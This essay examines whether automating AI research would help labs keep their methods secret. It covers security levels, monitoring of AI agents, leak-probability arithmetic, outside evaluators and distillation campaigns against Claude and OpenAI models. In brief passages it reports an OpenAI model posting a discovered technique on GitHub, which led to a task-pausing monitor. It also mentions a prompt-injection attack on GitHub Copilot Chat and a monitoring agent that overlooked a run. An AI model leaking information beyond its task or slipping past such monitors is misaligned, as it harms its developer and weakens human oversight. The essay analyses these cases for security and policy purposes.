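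Their fourth security level is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, roughly what a hundred specialists could do in a year with $10 million. At that level, developers who work with sensitive insights cannot use cloud-based coding assistants that communicate with an outside company, but they can use one that runs on the lab's own machines. A lab without a strong model of its own would therefore have to find one it could install itself, and might have to accept a weaker one.

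Access to rented models can also depend on who owns the supplier. Cursor makes a code editor that lets programmers choose among AI models, including OpenAI's. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had combined with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together. SpaceX completed the $60 billion purchase in August, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters.

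On 28 August, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI intended to end its contract to supply Cursor with models. It proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and ruled out providing future models. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, given what it called a history of contract violations by Musk's companies. It did not mention leaked research. The shutoff would also be incomplete, because IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own access keys.

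A lab that ran its research on rented AI workers could face the same situation. A takeover of another company might cut off much of the lab's workforce at a few months' notice, or give a rival control of the tool that handles its engineers' code. Human contractors pose a similar problem when a competitor buys their firm, but the lab can offer them jobs, while it cannot hire a rented model away from its owner.

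### What secrecy costs in research speed

A lab could reduce most of these risks by isolating its AI researchers, logging everything they do, erasing their memories and limiting what each one can read. Using AI researchers would also avoid some of the burdens that RAND's two strictest security levels place on staff, including travel restrictions, searches on leaving the building, mandatory reporting of relationships and possibly on-site housing.

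Restricting the AI systems would still slow research, and nobody seems to have measured by how much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the third level of security to impose noticeable constraints, and the fourth and fifth to reshape how an organisation works. The experts they consulted largely agreed that the strictest measures were burdensome, but disagreed about whether the extra security was worth it.

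**Isolation.** At RAND's fourth level, the most sensitive work runs on networks disconnected from the public internet. This would prevent most accidental posts and keep out much hostile text, but it would also cut agents off from other people's ideas. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the two agents made about 10,000 training runs and could read other contestants' public submissions. Both beat the best human result of 2,990 steps. In one phase, the researchers required every idea to be new so that the agents could not simply recombine published methods, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

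A lab could import public papers and code at intervals, although any import might contain hostile instructions. The delay between imports might not matter much, because neither agent reliably checked for new submissions once a run had started. Claude found one of its most useful methods only because a restart made it look again. This evidence comes from one small contest, and Prime Intellect regards its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. Better models may depend less on outside ideas.

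**Logging.** A complete log prevents a leak only if someone or something reads it in time. After the GitHub post and similar incidents, OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows each task throughout and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones and missed only low-severity cases. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

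Each pause takes up a person's time, and that person may learn about the research (see "The people who would still know"). A lab could have AI systems do the checking, but they make mistakes too and might overlook a leak. Prime Intellect's monitoring agent overlooked a run by OpenAI's Codex agent, so it reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had already reached 2,949.

An agent whose memory is erased has to rely on stored notes. Prime Intellect's agents kept a log so that a fresh agent could continue when the old one's working memory filled up and the system condensed it. Codex consulted and updated its notes constantly. If a lab erased the notes too, the next agent would repeat experiments that had already failed. As a compromise, RAND's fourth level has working copies of sensitive data expire after a set time or at the end of a project, while the originals stay in designated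 storage.

**Narrow access** may be the most expensive measure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with the researcher from their Slack example, who needs to know how the training recipe depends on the data she chooses. At the fourth level, two people cleared for the recipe must approve her request. She then receives a summary instead of the recipe itself. The summary contains a hidden marker that would identify her as the source of a leak, and the system puts export restrictions on any document she bases on the summary.

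A person can do other work while two colleagues consider a request, but thousands of agents that each finish an experiment within hours would make far more requests than two people could consider. If the lab let an AI system approve the requests and write the summaries, that system would need to read the material on both sides, like the assistant with access to every repository. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that AI researchers often have to combine insights from several areas. Agents meant to replace Hanson's large community of toolmakers would have to exchange many small discoveries, and each barrier between compartments would prevent some of that exchange.

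## The people who would still know

The third premise is that automation cuts the number of people who know a lab's discoveries. Even a lab whose researchers were all AI systems would have owners, managers, technicians and guards. Some of them would need to know a discovery itself to do their jobs, while others would need to know only its effect, such as that training now costs a third less. No lab seems to have published a list of who needs to know what, so the table's entries are judgements based on what each job involves.

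| Job | What the person has to know | Insight or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Setting research priorities | What each line of research proposes and why it might work | The insight, at least in outline |
| Judging results | What an experiment changed and whether the gain is real | The insight, often in detail |
| Running the computers | How much hardware a job needs and why it crashed | The effect, though the job gives access to files |
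| Security | Which files are sensitive and who opened them | Mostly the effect, unless a suspected leak needs investigating |
| Leading the company | What the research will cost, what it will deliver and when | Mostly the effect |
| Funding the company | Revenue, costs and prospects | The effect |

Only the first two jobs clearly require knowing the insight. Choosing sensibly between two lines of research requires knowing roughly what each proposes. Technicians can keep thousands of chips running without understanding the experiments on them, although they could still copy the files, as in the Google case.

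Investors need to know the least. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to the German investor page *Anthropic Aktie*. The prospectus gave third-quarter revenue of almost $17 billion, a figure buyers could judge without knowing how Anthropic trains its models.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic's June essay included a scenario in which people still control the direction of research, and companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Some of the 100 would be lawyers and salespeople, so perhaps a few dozen would need to know the research insights.

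### What people still do

For now, people do both jobs that require the insight. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

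By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that this measures how long the agents run, not how many researchers they are equivalent to. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Whoever intervenes has to look at what the agent is doing, but that person is probably the researcher who set the task and already knew about it.

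Newer evidence from Anthropic supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which METR took to mean that such contributions could come soon.

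Neither company has said how many of its people know a typical insight, or whether that number is falling. Automation could even raise it for a while, because researchers who get more done with AI are worth more to the company, which may then hire more of them.

However, AI may already be reducing how much colleagues learn about each other's work. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now post in one of its main technical support channels. It also reports that attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for help with experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. An engineer who asks another team why her training run keeps crashing usually has to explain what she is trying to do. If she asks an agent instead, one fewer person hears about the experiment. OpenAI presents the change as a gain in speed and does not discuss secrecy.

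At the same time, each remaining researcher may know more. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, so it deserves little trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, had already noted that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. But if the true figure is even half that estimate, one person now directs work that used to occupy a small team, and knows much of what that team would have known.

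### Five hundred people or twenty

An invented example shows why the number of people who know a secret matters. Suppose n people know it, and each leaks it independently at a rate of r per year. The chance that a given person keeps it for T years is exp(−rT). The secret holds only if all n people keep it, and the chance of that is the product of their individual chances, exp(−nrT). The table uses an r of 1%, which is a guess for illustration.

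| Who knows | Chance the secret holds for half a year | Chance it holds for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people | 8% | Practically nil |
| 100 people | 61% | 5% |
| 20 people | 90% | 55% |
| 20 people, with spies still obtaining one leak a year | 56% | 3% |

On these figures, a lab of 500 would almost certainly leak a secret within a year, while a lab of 20 would probably keep it. Over three years, the lab of 20 would have only a slightly better than even chance of keeping it. The third premise is therefore most useful to a lab that needs secrecy for months rather than years.

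The first three rows assume that r stays the same as the group shrinks, which is doubtful. Fewer people means fewer careless remarks and job moves, but a spy service doesn't cut its budget because its target has fewer staff. At 1% each, 500 people produce about five leaks a year. Suppose spies cause one of these, and gossip and job moves cause the other four. With 20 people, the four would fall in proportion, to 0.16. The spies, who can now concentrate on those 20, might still get their one leak a year, which gives the last row of the table.

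That row may be too pessimistic. A lab can protect 20 people much better than 500, and perhaps none of the 20 would take a bribe. But threats work better against a small group, since it's hard to intimidate a whole department. r would have to rise from 1% to 25% to cancel the benefit of the smaller group.

The example also assumes that all 500 people know the secret. In practice, most researchers know only part of what their lab has found, and the people who direct the research know far more. Suppose a lab with 500 insights has 500 staff, of whom 480 are specialists who know 20 insights each and 20 are senior people who know all of them. On average, about 39 people know each insight, including 19 specialists and the 20 senior people. If AI systems replace every specialist, the 20 senior people still know every insight.

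The staff has shrunk by a factor of 25, but the number of people who know a given insight has only halved. At 1% a year, the average share of insights that leak through these people falls from about 32% to 18%. This is probably the weakest point of the third premise, because automation removes the people who know least. Leaks would also become more uneven, since in most years nobody would leak anything, but in another year one person could take everything to a rival.

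People don't act independently, either. A researcher who leaves may persuade colleagues to come along, and a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. If people leave in groups, there are fewer occasions for a leak, so a secret has a better chance of surviving than the formula implies. But each leak does the lab more harm, because five engineers who leave together can rebuild a training pipeline that none of them could have remembered alone.

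A lab can reduce the number of people who know its discoveries without automating research. In 2025 Anthropic said it would introduce several clearance levels and decide by role which employees can see sensitive data, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. Such rules suit specialists, who can do their work while knowing only part of the lab's research. Automation would leave mostly people who each direct thousands of AI workers across all of that research, and the rules are much harder to apply to them.

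### Researchers who leave

A lab that cuts the number of people who know its secrets has to let some of them go, and they take what they know with them. If the lab in the example replaced 480 researchers within a year and one in ten of them joined a rival, 48 people would carry its methods to competitors, nearly ten times the five leaks it would expect in a normal year. A confidentiality agreement may stop them from handing over documents, but they would still remember which experiments failed.

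These researchers would have spent their last months at the lab helping to automate research, so they would leave knowing how it divides work among its agents, how it checks their results and where the agents go wrong. A rival that planned to automate its own research would pay well for that knowledge. It wouldn't have to offer them long careers, since a few months of conversation might be enough.

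But their knowledge would go out of date faster than before. METR estimates from benchmark scores that, in the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace. Benchmark scores do not show how quickly a particular insight loses its value. Still, if research speeds up, someone who left a year ago will know less of what matters now. Someone who has left also cannot reveal what the AI systems discover afterwards.

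A lab could avoid the worst of this by keeping its replaced researchers on the payroll, in other teams or on long paid leave. Their salaries would be small compared with what the lab spends on computers. It could also stop hiring and let the number of researchers fall slowly, but then it would wait years for the secrecy that automation is supposed to bring. A lab that automated quickly would probably leak more during the changeover and less afterwards.

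### Evaluators and auditors

Oversight can give outsiders access to a lab's research even as automation reduces the number of other people involved. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and championed having outside evaluators work inside the labs. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he also supported giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

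Anthropic described its arrangements for outside evaluation in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants outsiders to check its safety claims because it cannot publish all the evidence. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about training. The evaluators therefore have to see some of this unpublished evidence.

Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture, the basic design of its models, because evaluators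 may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture, after an internal review, when the stakes justify doing so. The six employees have signed binding agreements, and METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six employees' work.

Other outsiders see less. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at that level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It can do this by studying a model's capabilities, without learning how Anthropic trained the model.

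An evaluator can hardly find out how fast a lab's research is accelerating, and why, without learning about its methods. For its November assessment, which was separate from the work of the six embedded evaluators, METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential material that might speed up its competitors. If Anthropic is right about that material, people at METR know things that would help those competitors.

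METR is also a target. It disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case. A spy who wanted Anthropic's methods might find a nonprofit easier to break into than the lab, and one that works with several labs would be worth the effort.

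In the invented example, adding six evaluators to 20 insiders lowers the chance of keeping a secret for half a year from 90% to 88%, and for three years from 55% to 46%. That seems a modest increase in risk in exchange for outside scrutiny. The actual increase could be larger if evaluators are easier to attack than employees, or smaller if they have fewer reasons to join a rival. It would also be larger if a lab gave full access to auditors, government inspectors and several evaluation teams.

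So far, the published assessment has given rivals conclusions more than methods. They can read that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and that METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months. They also know when Anthropic finished training three unreleased models. A competitor might conclude from this that automating research is worth a larger investment, but it still doesn't know what to change. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

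### Warnings and methods

A whistleblower can likewise warn the public that a lab is close to losing control of its models without revealing how to train one. Field (2026) reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, so the signatories took none of a whistleblower's risks. But it was still a public warning from people with inside knowledge, and it didn't reveal any techniques.

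Evaluators can do the same. After the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra commented that, from her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The blogger thezvi quotes her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so her warning became public without it.

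Field interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities. Of the 20 who clearly addressed what companies would do with models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep their most capable models internal. Some interviewees also named pressures against secrecy, including insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting. News of a milestone is much less useful to a rival than the method behind it.

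In practice, whistleblowers can find it difficult to warn the public without revealing technical secrets. The public may dismiss a warning without evidence as more hype. To prove that a secret system does research on its own, an employee might have to show its logs, its results or the internal papers that describe it, and a rival could learn something from any of these. An evaluator who has seen the evidence can vouch for the warning without publishing that evidence, although everyone else then has to trust the evaluator. METR wrote that its redacted report left the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR considered ideal.

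When a lab lets fewer people know its methods, it usually also leaves fewer who could raise the alarm. Twenty people who know of a serious danger are far more likely than 500 to all stay silent about it. A change that the company considers better security could therefore leave the public worse informed, unless evaluators or regulators fill the missing employees' role.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, opposed secret development in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argued that secrecy would leave the hardest safety problems to a small group under great pressure, when many more outside experts could help find mistakes. He also argued that it would let a few company leaders or officials gain enormous power before anyone else knew enough to object.

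He had once worried that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He came to think they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would probably find out what was happening even if the American public did not. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

The objection is stronger against hiding progress than against hiding methods. A lab could publish its models' abilities, safety tests and accidents while keeping its training techniques secret, which is roughly what Anthropic says it is trying to do through METR. But the Manhattan Project is also a warning for a lab that wants to protect its techniques. Most of its more than 100,000 workers did not know what they were helping to build, but Klaus Fuchs, who passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, was one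 of the physicists who needed to know it to do their work.

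## What released products reveal

The fourth premise of the argument is that no other channel grows to replace the human ones. Products are an obvious candidate, because a company has to let strangers use what it sells. A chatbot's answers reveal as much when AI systems did the research behind it as when people did. A release can give away four things:

| What the release gives away | What a rival has to do | What the rival gains |
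|---|---|---|
| That something is possible | Read the announcement | A reason to look for a method |
| How the system behaves | Use it and measure it | Clues about its design |
| Outputs to train on | Collect a great many answers | Some of the system's abilities |
| Internal knowledge that the model absorbed in training | Ask the right questions | Possibly the method itself |

Released products can reveal exact details of a model's design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can partly infer a model's architecture from its benchmark results, outputs and response speed. Researchers have also used ordinary customer access to recover embedding matrices from OpenAI's models. These tables of numbers, which link a model's vocabulary to its internal workings, reveal something about the model's size but very little about how OpenAI trained it. Experts disagree widely about how much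 more anyone could extract this way.

### From o1 to R1

The best-known case of a product revealing an idea began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model. OpenAI announced that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and published charts of o1's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics exam. Accuracy rose as OpenAI used more computing power for this training and as the model spent longer on each question. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74%, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

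OpenAI did not reveal which problems it had trained o1 on, how it had calculated the rewards or what it had tried without success. It published a few complete examples of o1's reasoning but showed users only summaries. One of its stated reasons for hiding the full text was competitive advantage.

Even so, other labs learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked, so they could justify spending much more on it. Before that, a lab that tried it and got poor results could not tell whether it had made a mistake or the idea was bad.

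The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, whose weights anyone could download, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. The paper also describes an experimental version called R1-Zero. To make it, DeepSeek took an ordinary language model, gave it problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it for correct answers and for laying out its reasoning in a set format. It supplied no examples of good reasoning. R1-Zero's score on the same mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages, so for R1 DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning.

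DeepSeek certainly got the idea of lengthening a model's reasoning from o1, and its R1 paper credits OpenAI with being first to improve a model this way. But DeepSeek probably found the method for doing so largely by itself. It had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. In the R1 paper, it also describes trying and abandoning two approaches, searching through a tree of possible steps and grading each step separately. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used one or the other, and a company that already had OpenAI's method would have had less reason to test these guesses.

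Whether DeepSeek also trained on OpenAI's outputs is still in dispute. In early 2025 OpenAI was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek's rapid progress rested on efforts to "free-ride" on American labs. OpenAI does not seem to have published evidence that would let outsiders judge. DeepSeek had not publicly answered the 2026 allegations when Liu wrote, but during the journal *Nature*'s review of the R1 paper in 2025, it told the reviewers that it had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some containing text written by other companies' AI.

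Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success partly to "distillation from reasoning models", but they do not identify the models, and DeepSeek openly distilled its own, so this does not clearly support OpenAI. o1 was also hard to copy directly because its reasoning was hidden. A Berkeley group soon reproduced the basic effect of R1-Zero in a small model on a number game for about $30, so the method does not require imitating a stronger model.

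The o1 case shows that a product can reveal a direction for research within days, and that a capable rival may then need only a few months to follow it. It can't show how long DeepSeek would have taken without the hint. Once DeepSeek had published its method, every other lab could use it too.

None of this required an OpenAI employee to change jobs or talk. Automated research would probably make such hints more frequent, because a lab that discovers more has more to put into its products. That would raise g, the growth in leakage through routes other than people, in the formula from "The case that AI researchers would keep discoveries inside".

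### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing faulty software:

1. It collects or writes a large number of prompts, such as programs with bugs in them.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running each repaired program to see whether it works.
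4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain.
5. It tests the student on new bugs, finds out where it still fails, and collects more examples of that kind.

The fourth step works like ordinary language-model training. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of words or word fragments y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here q is the probability the student assigns to the next fragment of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and everything before that fragment. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same answer. A company that owns the teacher can also use the probabilities the teacher assigned to the fragments it did not choose, which makes each example more informative. An outsider usually sees only the finished text, and so needs more of it.

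The formula also explains why labs hide their models' reasoning. If a teacher answers a mathematics problem with a single number, the student learns from very few fragments and may learn the number without learning how to get there. Two pages of working would give the student a correction at every step, including the steps where the teacher finds an error and goes back.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models secretly and against its terms of service.

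### The copying that labs reported in 2026

That February post accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. In June Anthropic wrote to two US senators, accusing Alibaba, whose AI lab makes the Qwen models, of a similar campaign. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that this campaign involved almost 25,000 accounts and targeted abilities including software engineering and long tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives further figures, which Anthropic published in September.

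| Anthropic's statement | Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Over 16 million | Before 23 February |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
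| September | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models in 2025, and 151 million exchanges is almost 190 times as many. But an exchange may be only one turn in a long coding session, so the true ratio is probably lower.

OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI detected up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July that were meant to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It later found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts. OpenAI was not sure they all belonged to one group, but believed the core was associated with Moonshot.

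Business Today suggests that Moonshot may have used this material to train its model Kimi K3, but the dates make that doubtful for most of the material. The campaign began on 1 July and intensified later in the month, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Anything Moonshot gained from the requests of 24 and 25 July could only have helped a later model.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of making K3 by distilling a different teacher, Anthropic's model Fable. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude, and that an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it did so in a substantial share of its answers. This suggests distillation, but a model can also pick up the habit from Claude's answers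 on public web pages. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who thought the evidence for distillation was lacking, some of whom pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

The accused companies have said very little. Alibaba did not respond to the state-run Global Times for its article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article relies instead on Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime too. The Chinese government has called such accusations groundless.

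All the exchange counts come from Anthropic, and they indicate how hard a company tried but don't measure how much its models improved. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. It used the February accusations to argue for export controls on advanced chips, and in June it asked Congress to penalise the labs. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that the American companies have also been accused of training on other people's work without permission. US agencies also accused six Chinese companies in an advisory of 8 September, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much Chinese AI depends on distillation.

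### Abilities without the method

Even if all the accusations are true, most of what the accused companies took was not algorithmic insight. Distillation gives the student model some of the teacher's abilities, but the student's developer doesn't learn how the teacher acquired them.

Very different training methods can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a lab finds a way to train a model for a third of the usual cost, and the finished model answers exactly as it would have otherwise. A rival could collect a billion answers without learning that the discovery exists. Outputs reveal a method only to the extent that other methods would have produced different outputs. Discoveries that save money may therefore be the safest from distillation, although the lab might reveal them by cutting its prices.

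In its R1 paper, DeepSeek compared using a training method with imitating a model's answers. It started with a medium-sized Qwen model and trained one copy by reinforcement learning, the method behind R1-Zero. It trained another copy on answers from R1, without reinforcement learning. The first copy scored 47% on a mathematics exam and the second scored 72.6%. So a developer could get a better model by imitating R1, without knowing the method, than by applying the method to the same starting model. But imitation requires a strong model to copy, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current best would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

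A rival that relies on distillation must therefore wait for the leader's next model and copy again. Distillation may keep the rival's products close to the leader's while the leader's advantage in ideas keeps growing.

The line between the two is less clear for reasoning. A long chain of steps shows what behaviour the developer managed to train, such as checking an answer by a second route, and a good researcher can guess what reward would encourage it. Computer Weekly quotes OpenAI's February letter as saying that Chinese companies have moved beyond extracting reasoning to multi-stage processes that include generating artificial data, cleaning it on a large scale and training on preferences. Running such a process well takes research skill, and a company that can do it has learned something about training models, even if it learned from another company's outputs.

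A product that is itself good at AI research is a more serious exception. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used Claude to build internal training infrastructure and to research model architecture and the practice environments used in reinforcement learning. Alibaba would have been using Claude as an engineer, much as Anthropic does, rather than distilling it. If the claim is true, Alibaba got help finding its own methods, even though Anthropic's stayed secret.

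The same thing could happen on a much larger scale after automation. A lab whose models do most of its research will have a product that can do research for anyone who pays. Anthropic can refuse customers and close accounts, but the September figures suggest that determined customers come back under other names. Rivals who used the lab's models to make the same discoveries would technically be rediscovering them independently, not benefiting from a leak, but they would be using a tool the lab sold them.

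### Models trained on a lab's own research

A released model could also reveal a method directly if the lab trained it on internal material. The lab has a good reason to do this, because an AI system trained on its code, experiment logs and failed attempts should do better research there than one trained only on public papers. Automation will also produce many such records.

Language models can memorize parts of their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to repeat hundreds of passages word for word. Models are more likely to memorize passages that appear many times, and a lab's standard training settings might appear in thousands of files. A model trained on those files could also suggest a secret fix to a customer without reciting a passage, just as an internal assistant could suggest it to an engineer.

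There seems to be no documented case of a released model giving away its developer's secret methods. In the two closest incidents, both described in "Whether AI researchers keep secrets", the models exposed information they had not learned in training. The attack on GitHub Copilot Chat extracted code that the assistant could look up, and OpenAI's model posted on GitHub a technique it had discovered during the same task.

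The lack of known cases of chatbots leaking trade secrets is weak evidence of safety. A rival that got a useful secret this way would have no reason to announce it, and the lab might not notice one revealing answer among millions. But models also make up plausible technical details, so someone who asked a model how its developer trained it would have to run experiments to find out which answers were true. That is possible for a technique that can be tested in a small model, but expensive for one that only works in a large model.

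Of the four things a release can give away, this is the easiest for a lab to control. The lab can train one copy of a model on internal research and sell another that wasn't trained on it, but it then has two versions to train and test. The security boundary that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for models trained on sensitive insights would have much the same effect. Research could still leak if the lab took shortcuts, such as using its internal research model to write training data for the public one.

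### Selling or withholding

A lab could avoid these leaks by not releasing its best systems, but it would then need another source of money. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that this difficulty was smaller than people thought. He considered a future in which technology advances 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, but without a sudden jump, and claimed that the pressure on AI projects to make money would not grow nearly as much. DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He therefore thought a leading project could fund itself with money from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years while it kept its innovations to itself.

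A commenter on the post objected that this misunderstands why companies sell things. The commenter argued that a project must trade to get chips, energy and other people's technology, and that AI projects could ignore trade in 2019 only because they made little that anyone wanted to buy. Once their technology became useful, projects that sold it would grow much faster than those that kept it in house, because they could spend the income on more research. Kokotajlo accepted this for the long run, but replied that a project close to a breakthrough could find rich investors to fund it for a few years. He also agreed that a company will sell access whenever it can do so without revealing how the technology works.

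That last point matters more than it may have seemed to in 2019. Distillation copies abilities much better than methods, so a lab that mainly wants to protect its methods can sell access fairly safely. It has a stronger reason to withhold a model if it also wants to deny rivals the model's abilities, especially the ability to do research.

The sums involved have also changed since 2019. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in nearly $340 billion over five years. The money from its share offering would replace that revenue for a little over a year. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Kokotajlo, because a lab that stopped selling would also save the cost of serving customers and could use the chips for research. But investors knew about the revenue when they bought the shares, and many would presumably want it to continue, though a government might be more willing to wait.

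*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the interviews behind Field's article in the previous section. Of the 25 researchers, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Among those who gave a clear answer about release, half predicted internal-only models, 20% predicted public release, and the rest predicted something in between.

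Twelve interviewees mentioned competitive advantage as a reason for labs to keep models secret, ten mentioned limited computing power, and only six mentioned security or the spread of abilities to others. One estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a lab would earn more by using its best model than by selling access to it, which partly answers the objection about trade. Ten mentioned the need for revenue and investment as a reason to release models. A startup founder said that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that people overestimate the chance that labs will keep models secret.

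The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the copying that Anthropic has reported, so concern about distillation may have grown since. The sample is also small and was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25.

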